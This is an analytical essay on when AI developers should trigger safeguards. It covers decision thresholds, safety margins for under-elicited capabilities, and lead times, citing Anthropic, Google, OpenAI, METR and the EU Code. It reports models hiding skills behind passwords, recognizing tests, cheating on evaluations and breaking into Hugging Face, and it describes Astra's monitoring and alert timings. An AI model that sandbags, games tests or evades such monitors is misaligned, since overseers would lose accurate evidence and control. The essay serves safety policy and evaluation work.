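The decision rule helps show what such a result is worth. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that its model doubles a novice's odds, and counts that as dangerous. A harmful model would still produce a non-significant result 64% of the time, and a harmless one about 95% of the time. After seeing a non-significant result, the developer should lower its probability only to about 14%:

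$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.64}{0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.14$$

Using the exact counts, which slightly favored the people without AI, would lower the probability to roughly 9%. Both figures are above 5%, so the safeguards should stay on. A trial with the 90% chance of detection the researchers planned for could have lowered the probability to under 3%, and the developer could then have removed the safeguards.

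Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. A good written answer may not help someone who cannot keep cells alive, and people in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial's participants may also have used AI poorly, since 40% of those who had it never uploaded a picture for it to analyze. Companies also launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to a METR post (2026) by one of its authors.

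Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. This is a believable description of how governments respond, since officials usually want stronger evidence to impose a burden on everyone than a company needs to accept one itself. But it does not follow from the decision rule, because a regulator that agreed with Anthropic about the probability and the consequences would have the same reason to act. The precaution also had some influence, as other companies adopted similar filters for biological weapons.

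### Cheap first steps and later confirmation

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by not tying every safeguard to a single bar. *F* + *M* is simply the harm that a safeguard would prevent, so each additional measure is worth taking when the probability exceeds its cost divided by the harm it would prevent. The table uses invented numbers and a total possible harm of 20 units:

| Additional measure | Cost | Further harm prevented | Worth taking above |
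|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring and more tests | 0.1 | 4 | 2.5% |
| A narrow filter | 0.9 | 12 | 7.5% |
| Blocking the whole subject, except for vetted users | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |

At a probability of 20%, the developer should add the monitoring and the narrow filter but leave the rest of the subject open. It can then tighten or loosen the safeguards one step at a time as new evidence comes in. Because the first steps impose little burden, the developer also has less reason to deny that a model might be near a threshold.

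Anthropic's 2025 policy included steps of this kind for cases where the company could not put the full ASL-3 safeguards in place at once. It could make its monitoring more sensitive, block certain answers or switch to a weaker model for one subject. It promised to choose the measure that disrupted customers least among those that were safe enough. It would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights only if these measures failed. Deleting weights is a poor response to a 20% probability because nobody can undo it if the alarm proves false.

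Sending a request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, is less disruptive than refusing it, because a student with a routine question still gets an answer. Giving vetted users access reduces the burden on professionals if the checks are quick and small laboratories can pass them.

A developer that acts early should later check whether it was right to, because temporary measures can easily become permanent. The post for METR proposes large randomized trials about twice a year, with quick tests for each model in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. A group of large AI companies could afford that, but would have more trouble finding people able to run such trials. The developer should say beforehand which results would lead it to loosen or tighten the safeguards.

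This approach works only when the developer can reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that runs the model on its own servers can strengthen the filters that day. But a company cannot recall published weights, so it has to confirm how dangerous the model is before publishing them.

### Who bears the costs

People disagree widely about *M*, so the rule is less precise than it looks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, the 65 who answered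 again lowered their median to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate of the risk of an outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year. If there were a 5% chance that AI had reached that level, safeguards that removed all the added risk would be worth up to $200 million a year. Someone with a different estimate of the outbreak risk could easily get a figure ten times higher or lower.

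*F* is disputed as well. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable for the company, but a biologist who loses access to the best available model may disagree. Users also pay for some false alarms, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that its biology filters block before the model has answered. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

The harm from a missed danger falls mostly on people who have no say in the decision and may never have used the model. A developer that bears all of *F* but only 1 of the 19 units of *M* would, if it considered only its own interest, wait until the probability reached 50%. That is the same bar as for a label on a capability ladder, and it is ten times too high for everyone else. People who bear the danger but get nothing from the model would want safeguards at almost any probability. A developer should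 therefore publish the probability at which it will act and the losses it has counted, including other people's, so that biologists and the public can challenge the figures before a model reaches the threshold.

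## Allowing for tests that understate what a model can do

Developers judge how likely a model is to be dangerous largely from test results, which often understate what the model can do. They therefore need a *safety margin*, the distance between the measured capability level that triggers a response and the level they believe is dangerous. The margin's size should depend on the errors it has to cover. More testing reduces only some of these errors.

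### Where the errors come from

| Source of error | Effect on the measured ability | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Too high or too low | More questions and repeated runs |
| A test that differs from the real task | Too high or too low | Tests closer to the threat, including trials with people |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Better prompts and tools, more computing power, further training |
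| Later improvements to the same model | Too low by the time they arrive | Forecasts and repeated tests |
| A model that recognizes tests or underperforms on them | Usually too low | Review of its reasoning, further training, evidence from ordinary use |

Random noise is the easiest source of error to deal with. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly could easily have answered 35 or 45 of another 100 equally hard questions. The *standard error* is the typical size of this error, and asking four times as many questions halves it.

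A mismatch between the test and the real task is harder to correct because it can make the result too high or too low. Models can look more capable than they are if they have seen the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR uses to test AI agents, have public solutions, which models have almost certainly seen in training. It is unclear how many of these 64 tasks are among the 97 in METR's best-known benchmark.

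People can also misread what a test measures. METR's "time horizon" expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people. In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision, and added that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

The remaining three sources mostly make a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators may not give it the tools or computing power that a determined user would. Someone may find a better way to use the same model months later. The model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, or perform below its ability for some other reason, and evaluators can't tell this from the score alone.

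METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can raise a score even when the model lacks the ability being tested. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

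### How large the elicitation gap can be

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score evaluators get from a model and the score the most capable likely user could get from it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to quantify the gains available without costly retraining in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed five kinds of published techniques: tools, prompting methods, programs that organize a model's work into steps, ways of choosing among several answers, and methods of generating training data. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power the developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement.

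Most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Where a technique needed further training, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. Davidson and colleagues used other people's results rather than running their own experiments, and the models they covered are now very old. Their figures are still a useful warning because they suggest that a cheap technique can improve performance as much as a new generation of model.

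In a much more recent case, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points depending on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for anything dangerous, but a safety evaluator who made the equivalent choice of harness could be wrong by a similar amount.

Evaluators usually cannot know how much ability they have failed to find. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues got around this by training language models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to recover the skill without it. Better prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training worked on the models built to be most resistant. An evaluator who has tried only prompts therefore has fairly weak evidence that an ability is absent.

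Many companies promise less than this. METR found in December 2025 that seven of the twelve published safety policies included an intention to draw out a model's full ability during evaluations. Magic and xAI had capability thresholds but no such provision, and METR also singled them out for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Weak elicitation does the most damage when a company relies on benchmarks this way, because the company can conclude from a low score alone that a model is below the threshold.

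### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% on some test. Its latest model scores 40%, with a standard error of 5 points. To be reasonably safe, the developer works out an upper bound that the model's true ability would exceed only 5% of the time. If *s* is the score, *g* the assumed elicitation gap and *σ* the standard error, the bound is

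$$U = s + g + 1.645\,\sigma$$

The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, which has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard errors above the middle. Here, allowing for noise of 1.645 standard errors adds about 8 points. The safeguards go on if the bound is above 60%.

| Assumed elicitation gap | Upper bound | Chance that the model is past 60% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | Far below 1% | No safeguards |
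| 10 points | 58% | 2% | No safeguards |
| 15 points | 63% | 16% | Safeguards |
| 10 points, but uncertain by about 5 | 62% | 8% | Safeguards |

The chances in the table assume that the developer had no strong view of the model's ability before the test. Readers can compare them directly with the 5% bar from the earlier example, where a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The test result is the same in every row, so the assumption about elicitation decides the outcome. The last row shows a mistake that is easy to make. A developer whose best guess is 10 points may simply add 10 and feel safe, but if the guess could easily be off by 5 points, that uncertainty has to go into the bound as well. (The two errors combine to about 7 points, not 10, because they are unlikely to be large in the same direction at once.)

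Adding test questions lets the developer tolerate a larger gap without safeguards, but never one of more than 20 points, because 40% plus 20 points is already at the danger line. With about 96 questions, the standard error is 5 points and the developer can do without safeguards if the gap is below 11.8 points. With 384 questions, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the limit rises to 15.9 points.

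On a capability ladder, the same result would be reported as 40% with a standard error of 5 points, along with a description of the harness. Adding 10 or 15 points would credit the model with an ability nobody had seen it use. If someone later gets the same model to score 55%, the ladder's maintainers can publish the new score, and the earlier underestimate will have done little harm. But a developer that had left safeguards off because of the lower score might by then have allowed harm that it can't undo.

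### Anthropic's sixfold buffer and 1% budget

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, counted a model as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous ability immediately or could gain it through elicitation work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant less than $1 million. The work included further training, tools and better prompts, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time.

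The same policy also set the safety margin at a factor of six in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An evaluation was meant to give a warning while a model had at most a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected the danger to begin. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level by a factor of 1.5.

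The great advantage of these rules was that an outsider could check them. But a factor of 1.5 is little protection against the gains that Davidson and colleagues described. The 1% budget covered only known techniques, so any technique discovered later would have used up part of the buffer. If a new technique improved the model as much as five times the training compute would, the model could have passed the danger line between two tests.

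A factor of six is also hard to translate into a test score. Suppose the danger line is again 60%, and scores rise by 10 points each time effective compute doubles. Six times as much compute is about 2.6 doublings, so the alarm should sound at 34%. If scores rise by only 5 points per doubling, it should sound at 47%. A model that scores 40% would set off the first alarm but not the second. The developer has to estimate this rate from earlier, weaker models, which works badly if an ability appears suddenly.

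Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It had found that new research can make specific methods outdated, and it judged the science of evaluations too immature to predict the precise buffer a model needed. It instead required evaluators to match a realistic attacker's efforts and show that a model was far enough from each threshold, an approach its 2025 policy still followed. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted.

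Matching what an attacker could get a model to do is a better goal for testers than spending 1% of the training cost, because testers who spend a large budget on the wrong technique can miss capabilities that thousands of users with small budgets may find. But the change made the policy harder to enforce. Anthropic's financial records would have shown whether it had spent 1%, while whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is a matter of judgment.

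### Google's exception for AI research

Google also mentions a "safety buffer" but doesn't say how large it is. Its evaluators try to give a model suitable tools and computing power, so that they measure the systems people are likely to build with it. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative.

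Google makes an exception for the ability to do AI research. It does not expect any other group to try significantly harder at this than it does, since AI research is its business. It may therefore use evidence of how much its own research has sped up, in addition to tests, to decide whether a model is near a threshold for this ability.

The reasoning is partly sound. A biological attacker might spend a year on a problem that Google's evaluators worked on for two weeks, but few outsiders could spend more on AI research than Google. Real use also avoids most of the mismatch between a test and the task. However, the exception accounts only for outsiders who try harder today. Google's own researchers may learn to use the same model much better over the next six months, so Google still needs a margin for later improvements.

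A company's experience with its own models can also be hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The argument was based partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

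METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this much better access did not remove the difficulty. METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. A company that relies on its own experience avoids some of the weaknesses of testing, but outsiders can check very little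 of what it concludes.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But if the standard is whether the company can rule a capability out, a plausible crossing should be enough to trigger the response.

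### What the EU asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, requires a safety margin in Measure 4.1 (quoted in part by METR). Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached, so that there is always a tier from which to measure the margin.

Measure 4.1 then requires signatories to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The first concerns the source of the risk, for example if a model's capabilities improve after the assessment. The second concerns the assessment itself, and the Code mentions both under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The third concerns the safeguards, which people may find ways around.

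This list covers most of the errors in the first table and, unusually, includes the developer's own record among the things to consider. But it doesn't specify how large a gap to assume or how to estimate one. In the earlier example, one signatory could assume a gap of 10 points and another a gap of 15. Both could justify their choice and comply with the Code, yet only one would apply safeguards to the same model with the same score. The requirement will therefore be most useful if regulators ask signatories to disclose the gap they assumed and how they arrived at it.

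### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

A margin can correct for a test that somewhat understates what a model can do, but it cannot help much if the test would give the same result whether or not the danger was present. METR raised this concern about Anthropic twice in 2026.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive its alignment assessment was, since the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the assessment.

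The second review concerned Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, particularly its section on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argued there that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. It also listed the main ways it might be wrong: these capabilities might be stronger than it believed, they might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognize evaluations more often than it thought.

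In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

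The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

A simple calculation shows why the doubt about detection matters so much. Suppose that before an assessment, the probability of high risk is 20%. The method gives a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. After a reassuring result, the probability of high risk is

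$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.80}{0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

The assessment has hardly changed anything, regardless of its length. Developers can partly measure this weakness by planting known problems and counting how many the method finds. A method that missed 80% of them should carry very little weight.

The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the models' limited capabilities, and hence on tests that may understate those capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An argument from limited capability weakens as models improve, and it may also become harder to tell when the argument no longer holds.

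### Whether a margin is false precision

If nobody can calculate the elicitation gap, a margin of exactly 10 points may look like a guess presented as a measurement. It could make the developer overconfident. Worse, a developer that wants to release a model can try several margins and keep the one that permits the release.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the related field of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on companies' alignment benchmarks. A precise margin around such a measurement would mean very little.

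But leaving out the margin is also a guess. A developer that compares the raw score of 40% with the danger line of 60% assumes that the test does not understate the model's ability at all, which hardly anyone believes. The danger line is inexact too. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated success on half of a list of tasks as a sign that a model could begin to replicate itself and needed ASL-3 protection. In 2024, Anthropic decided that such abilities did not require that standard and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. Every number in the comparison is an estimate, so it makes little sense to object only to the margin.

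Developers can avoid most of the false precision by publishing the gap at which their decision would change, rather than claiming to know the actual gap. In the example, their decision would change at 11.8 points. Critics can then argue about whether a determined user could get 12 more points out of the model, which is a much easier question than how large the gap is. If the model had scored 5%, the published gap would be 47 points, and even people who disagreed strongly about elicitation might agree that the model was safe. If it had scored 50%, the published gap would be under 2 points, and the developer should apply the safeguards without further debate.

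A developer can also base its margin on its past models. For each of its last ten models, it could compare the score at launch with the best score anyone had got from the model a year later. If nine of the ten had gained 18 points or less, 18 points would be a defensible starting margin for the next model. Ten models are a small sample, and new techniques may bring larger gains than old ones, so the developer should round up. It should also fix the margin before it sees the new model's score, so that it isn't tempted to choose a convenient one.

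The objection succeeds when a model may be deliberately hiding an ability. Its past scores and those of other models are then little help in estimating the gap between what it shows and what it can do, which could be as large as the ability itself. Any margin wide enough to be safe would be too wide to be useful. Anthropic recommends that once models can automate research, developers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety. A developer that cannot rule this out should stop using low scores as a reason to leave safeguards off. It can train the model further on the task to see whether the ability appears, or assume the ability is there and test whether the safeguards would hold.

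## Leaving enough time to put safeguards in place

Even an accurate test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. The developer may then resume training, and the necessary safeguards may take months to build. A trigger therefore has to fire early enough for the developer to build them before the model becomes dangerous. The *lead time* is the time from when the trigger fires to when working safeguards are in place. A capability ladder needs no such allowance, because judges can backdate a late verdict.

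### Where the time goes

Part of the delay comes before anyone knows that a model has passed the alarm level. If a developer tests every three months, a model can pass that level the day after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Evaluators then have to run the tests and interpret the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. A trial with human participants takes much longer. The laboratory study of novices took eight weeks.

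Next, someone has to decide what the results mean for the company. This can take a single night, as it did for Astra, or several weeks if a board has to agree. Engineers then build the safeguards, and other people try to get around them before anyone relies on them. An invented schedule might look like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Interval between tests | 3 months |
| Testing and analysis | 1.5 months |
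| Decision | 0.5 months |
| Building and checking safeguards | 5 months |
| Total delay | 10 months |

### The lead-time rule

Let *D* be the number of months in which capability doubles, and *L* the total delay in months. During the delay, capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*. If danger begins at level *T*, the alarm has to sit at or below

$$A = \frac{T}{2^{L/D}}$$

If capability doubles every four months, it doubles two and a half times during a ten-month delay, so the alarm must be set a factor of about 5.7 below the danger line. If it doubles every seven months, the factor is about 2.7. If danger began with tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the alarm would be set at about 7 hours in the first case and 15 hours in the second.

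If a developer assumes that capability doubles every seven months and sets its alarm at 15 hours, but capability actually doubles every four months, it will have only 5.7 months to prepare and its safeguards will be more than four months late. If it instead sets the alarm by assuming four months and the doubling time is actually seven, it will have 17.5 months, which is seven and a half more than it needs.

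A developer that finds the alarm inconveniently low can try to shorten the delay instead. Here is the effect of several changes to the schedule, with a doubling time of four months:

| Change | Total delay | Distance below the danger line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5.7 times |
| Test every six months | 13 months | 9.5 times |
| Test every six weeks | 8.5 months | 4.4 times |
| Build and check the safeguards in advance | 5 months | 2.4 times |
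| Pause development while building and checking them | 5 months of growth | 2.4 times |

In this example, preparing the safeguards in advance helps much more than testing twice as often. Pausing development while the safeguards are built has the same effect in the formula, because capability doesn't grow during those five months. However, advance work is wasted if the danger never comes, while a pause delays the developer without slowing its competitors.

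The rule assumes that capability grows smoothly, but it jumps with each new model. If capability doubles every four months on average and a company trains a new model every eight months, each model will be about four times as capable as the one before. If the alarm is set 2.7 times below the danger line, a model just short of the alarm could be followed by one well above the danger line, with none in between to set off the alarm. The developer can avoid this only by testing during training as well as afterward.

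Many tests are scored as percentages, which cannot keep doubling. For these tests, the developer can multiply the delay in months by the number of points gained per month, and set the alarm that far below the danger level. If danger begins at 60% and scores rise by 2 points a month, a ten-month delay means the alarm belongs at 40%. The developer should compare the alarm level with its upper bound for the model's ability, which includes the margin for test error, and not with the raw score.

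This early alarm only needs to start work on the safeguards. In the example, a model at 45% does not yet need filters that would turn away biologists, but somebody should be building those filters. A false alarm at this stage wastes some engineers' time but does not affect users, so a developer can set the threshold cautiously.

### How fast capability grows

The best-known published doubling times are for METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave different doubling times for different starting years. METR later corrected an error in its method, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days as of October 2026.

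| Trend | Doubling time | Factor for a ten-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.9 |
| Since 2023, corrected | 129 days | 5.1 |
| Since 2024, before the correction | 89 days | 11 |

The 95% range for the 129-day figure is 104 days (a factor of 7.6) to 158 days (a factor of 3.8). A cautious developer would use 104 days, because putting safeguards in place too early does less harm than putting them in place too late.

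Even a precise figure would be only a rough measure of dangerous capability. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The trend is therefore most relevant to triggers for automated AI research and hacking. It is of little use for judging whether a novice with a chatbot could grow a virus, because the obstacle there may be manual skill.

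The measurements are also weakest for the most capable models. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Changing the set of tasks also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

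A developer can get a more relevant figure by plotting its own models' scores on the test it uses to trigger safeguards. With only a handful of models, the trend will be noisy, but it will track the right ability. METR's figures can serve as a check. If a developer assumes that hacking ability doubles once a year while METR finds a doubling every four months on related tasks, the developer should have to explain the difference.

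### Google's alert thresholds

Google's alert thresholds account for delay by signaling that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google can base them on test results, expert judgment and other information, and may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is making its safety buffer too small. This amounts to updating *D* in the formula as Google learns more.

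But the definition covers only the interval between assessments. In the ten-month schedule, with a doubling time of four months, an alert that allows only for the three months between tests would be set a factor of 1.7 below the danger line. A model just under the alert could reach the danger line around the next test, before anyone had started on safeguards. To allow for the other seven months as well, the alert would have to be set a factor of 5.7 below the line.

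Google reduces this problem by applying safeguards, "where appropriate", before a model reaches a critical level. But it may choose the specific measures only once a model reaches that level, because it cannot always predict what will work. Starting late on filters for a public product mostly delays the release. Delaying the release doesn't protect a model's weights, because a thief can take them before then.

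Google also times its assessments by changes to its models rather than at fixed intervals. It runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, then checks later versions for meaningful gains after each round of post-training. This makes sense, since an unchanged model rarely needs a new test, but outsiders cannot tell how many months of capability growth an alert has to cover.

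### Anthropic's test intervals

Anthropic made its 2023 buffer, a sixfold increase in effective compute, larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue safely during an evaluation. The buffer was 1.5 times the interval. Anthropic later estimated that the computing power used for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms 2.8-fold, or about 12-fold together. At that rate, effective compute grows 1.5-fold in about two months.

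Two months could be enough to finish the tests but not to build ASL-3 safeguards. The 2023 policy therefore required Anthropic to pause training if the safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure these improvements. At the growth rate above, a fourfold increase takes just under seven months, so both conditions would be met at about the same time.

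Anthropic had previously tested for such improvements every three months. It lengthened the interval because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. That is a good reason, but the change also lengthened the possible delay before work on safeguards began. The 2024 policy allowed about a month for testing and the decision, so the delay could be up to seven months, compared with four under the old interval. With capability doubling every four months, it could grow by a factor of 3.4 in that time instead of 2.

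Two other provisions partly made up for this. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were in place. It also set a checkpoint well below its threshold for automated AI research, at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and aimed to have its ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by the time a model reached it. The checkpoint is close to the lead-time rule, since the lower level starts the preparations for the higher one.

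Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already publicly analyzed, it also publishes an analysis within 30 days. These deadlines keep the public informed, but they start when Anthropic reaches a conclusion, so they do not limit how long a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

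### Forecasts under the EU Code

In the EU Code of Practice, Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that has defined tiers for a risk to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Between full assessments, companies must also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development.

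A forecast becomes useful when the developer compares it with the time its safeguards will take. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that its model will reach the next tier within four months, 30% within eight and 50% within twelve, and its safeguards take eight months to build. Even if it starts today, there is a 30% chance that the model will reach that tier before the safeguards are ready. A company willing to accept only a 5% chance is already late, and should start building the safeguards and plan for a pause.

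Measure 1.1 also requires a general description of the safeguards needed at each tier, but not an estimate of how long they will take to build. With that estimate, a regulator could see whether a company had left itself enough time.

### From the first warning to Astra's release

OpenAI's experience with Astra gives these delays real dates, all in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High for cybersecurity |
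| July | A different, unreleased model breaks into Hugging Face |
| August 6–7 | OpenAI concludes overnight that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and announces this the next day |
| August 18 | Many Astra workloads are still on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |

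The first warning came from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI restricted Astra's access, paused work that did not meet the new requirements, and required isolated test environments and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It also promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organizations on further tests, and to tell outside testers what security they would need.

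According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors checked the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which looked for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. From August 7, this monitoring covered every use of Astra with tools, not only training and evaluation.

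Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the model in the monitored workloads only, so it takes up much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total compute.

The system allows 30 minutes to raise an alert. If the alert is highest-priority, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are supposed to pause the activity. An hour is quick for a human team but may be slow for this threat, since Anthropic's Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on Windows.

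By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra's abilities. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

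In expert-led tests, Astra also took over a computer through a hardened browser and combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems, and these examples cover only a few, so the company had to use its judgment. It was reasonable not to wait for more examples.

Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests that used jailbreaks to get help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to customers' use of Astra with tools. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

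### Two pauses with different causes

OpenAI paused work for two separate reasons that summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, including some training for Astra. During those two weeks, it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring.

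The steps that began on August 7 came from the Preparedness Framework. They applied specifically to Astra and had no fixed duration, because each workload could resume only when it met the stricter requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

News coverage could easily lead readers to conclude that the trigger had caused the two-week pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at the Critical level, and then described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI also gave both events as reasons for slowing down in its August 18 post, but stated in its September 1 post that the two-week pause followed the break-in.

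OpenAI paused training for two weeks after an accident, which it might have done without any framework. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that a threshold can change a company's behavior before the model has caused harm.

### Safeguards that take weeks and safeguards that take years

The right distance for an alarm depends mostly on which safeguard it is for. This table uses a doubling time of four months and counts only the time to put each safeguard in place:

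| Safeguard | Time | Factor below the danger line |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping risky research runs | Immediate | 1 |
| Stricter isolation, monitoring and refusals for Astra | About 1 month | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Up to 20 months | 32 |
| Security against the most capable states | Assumed to be 3 years | 512 |

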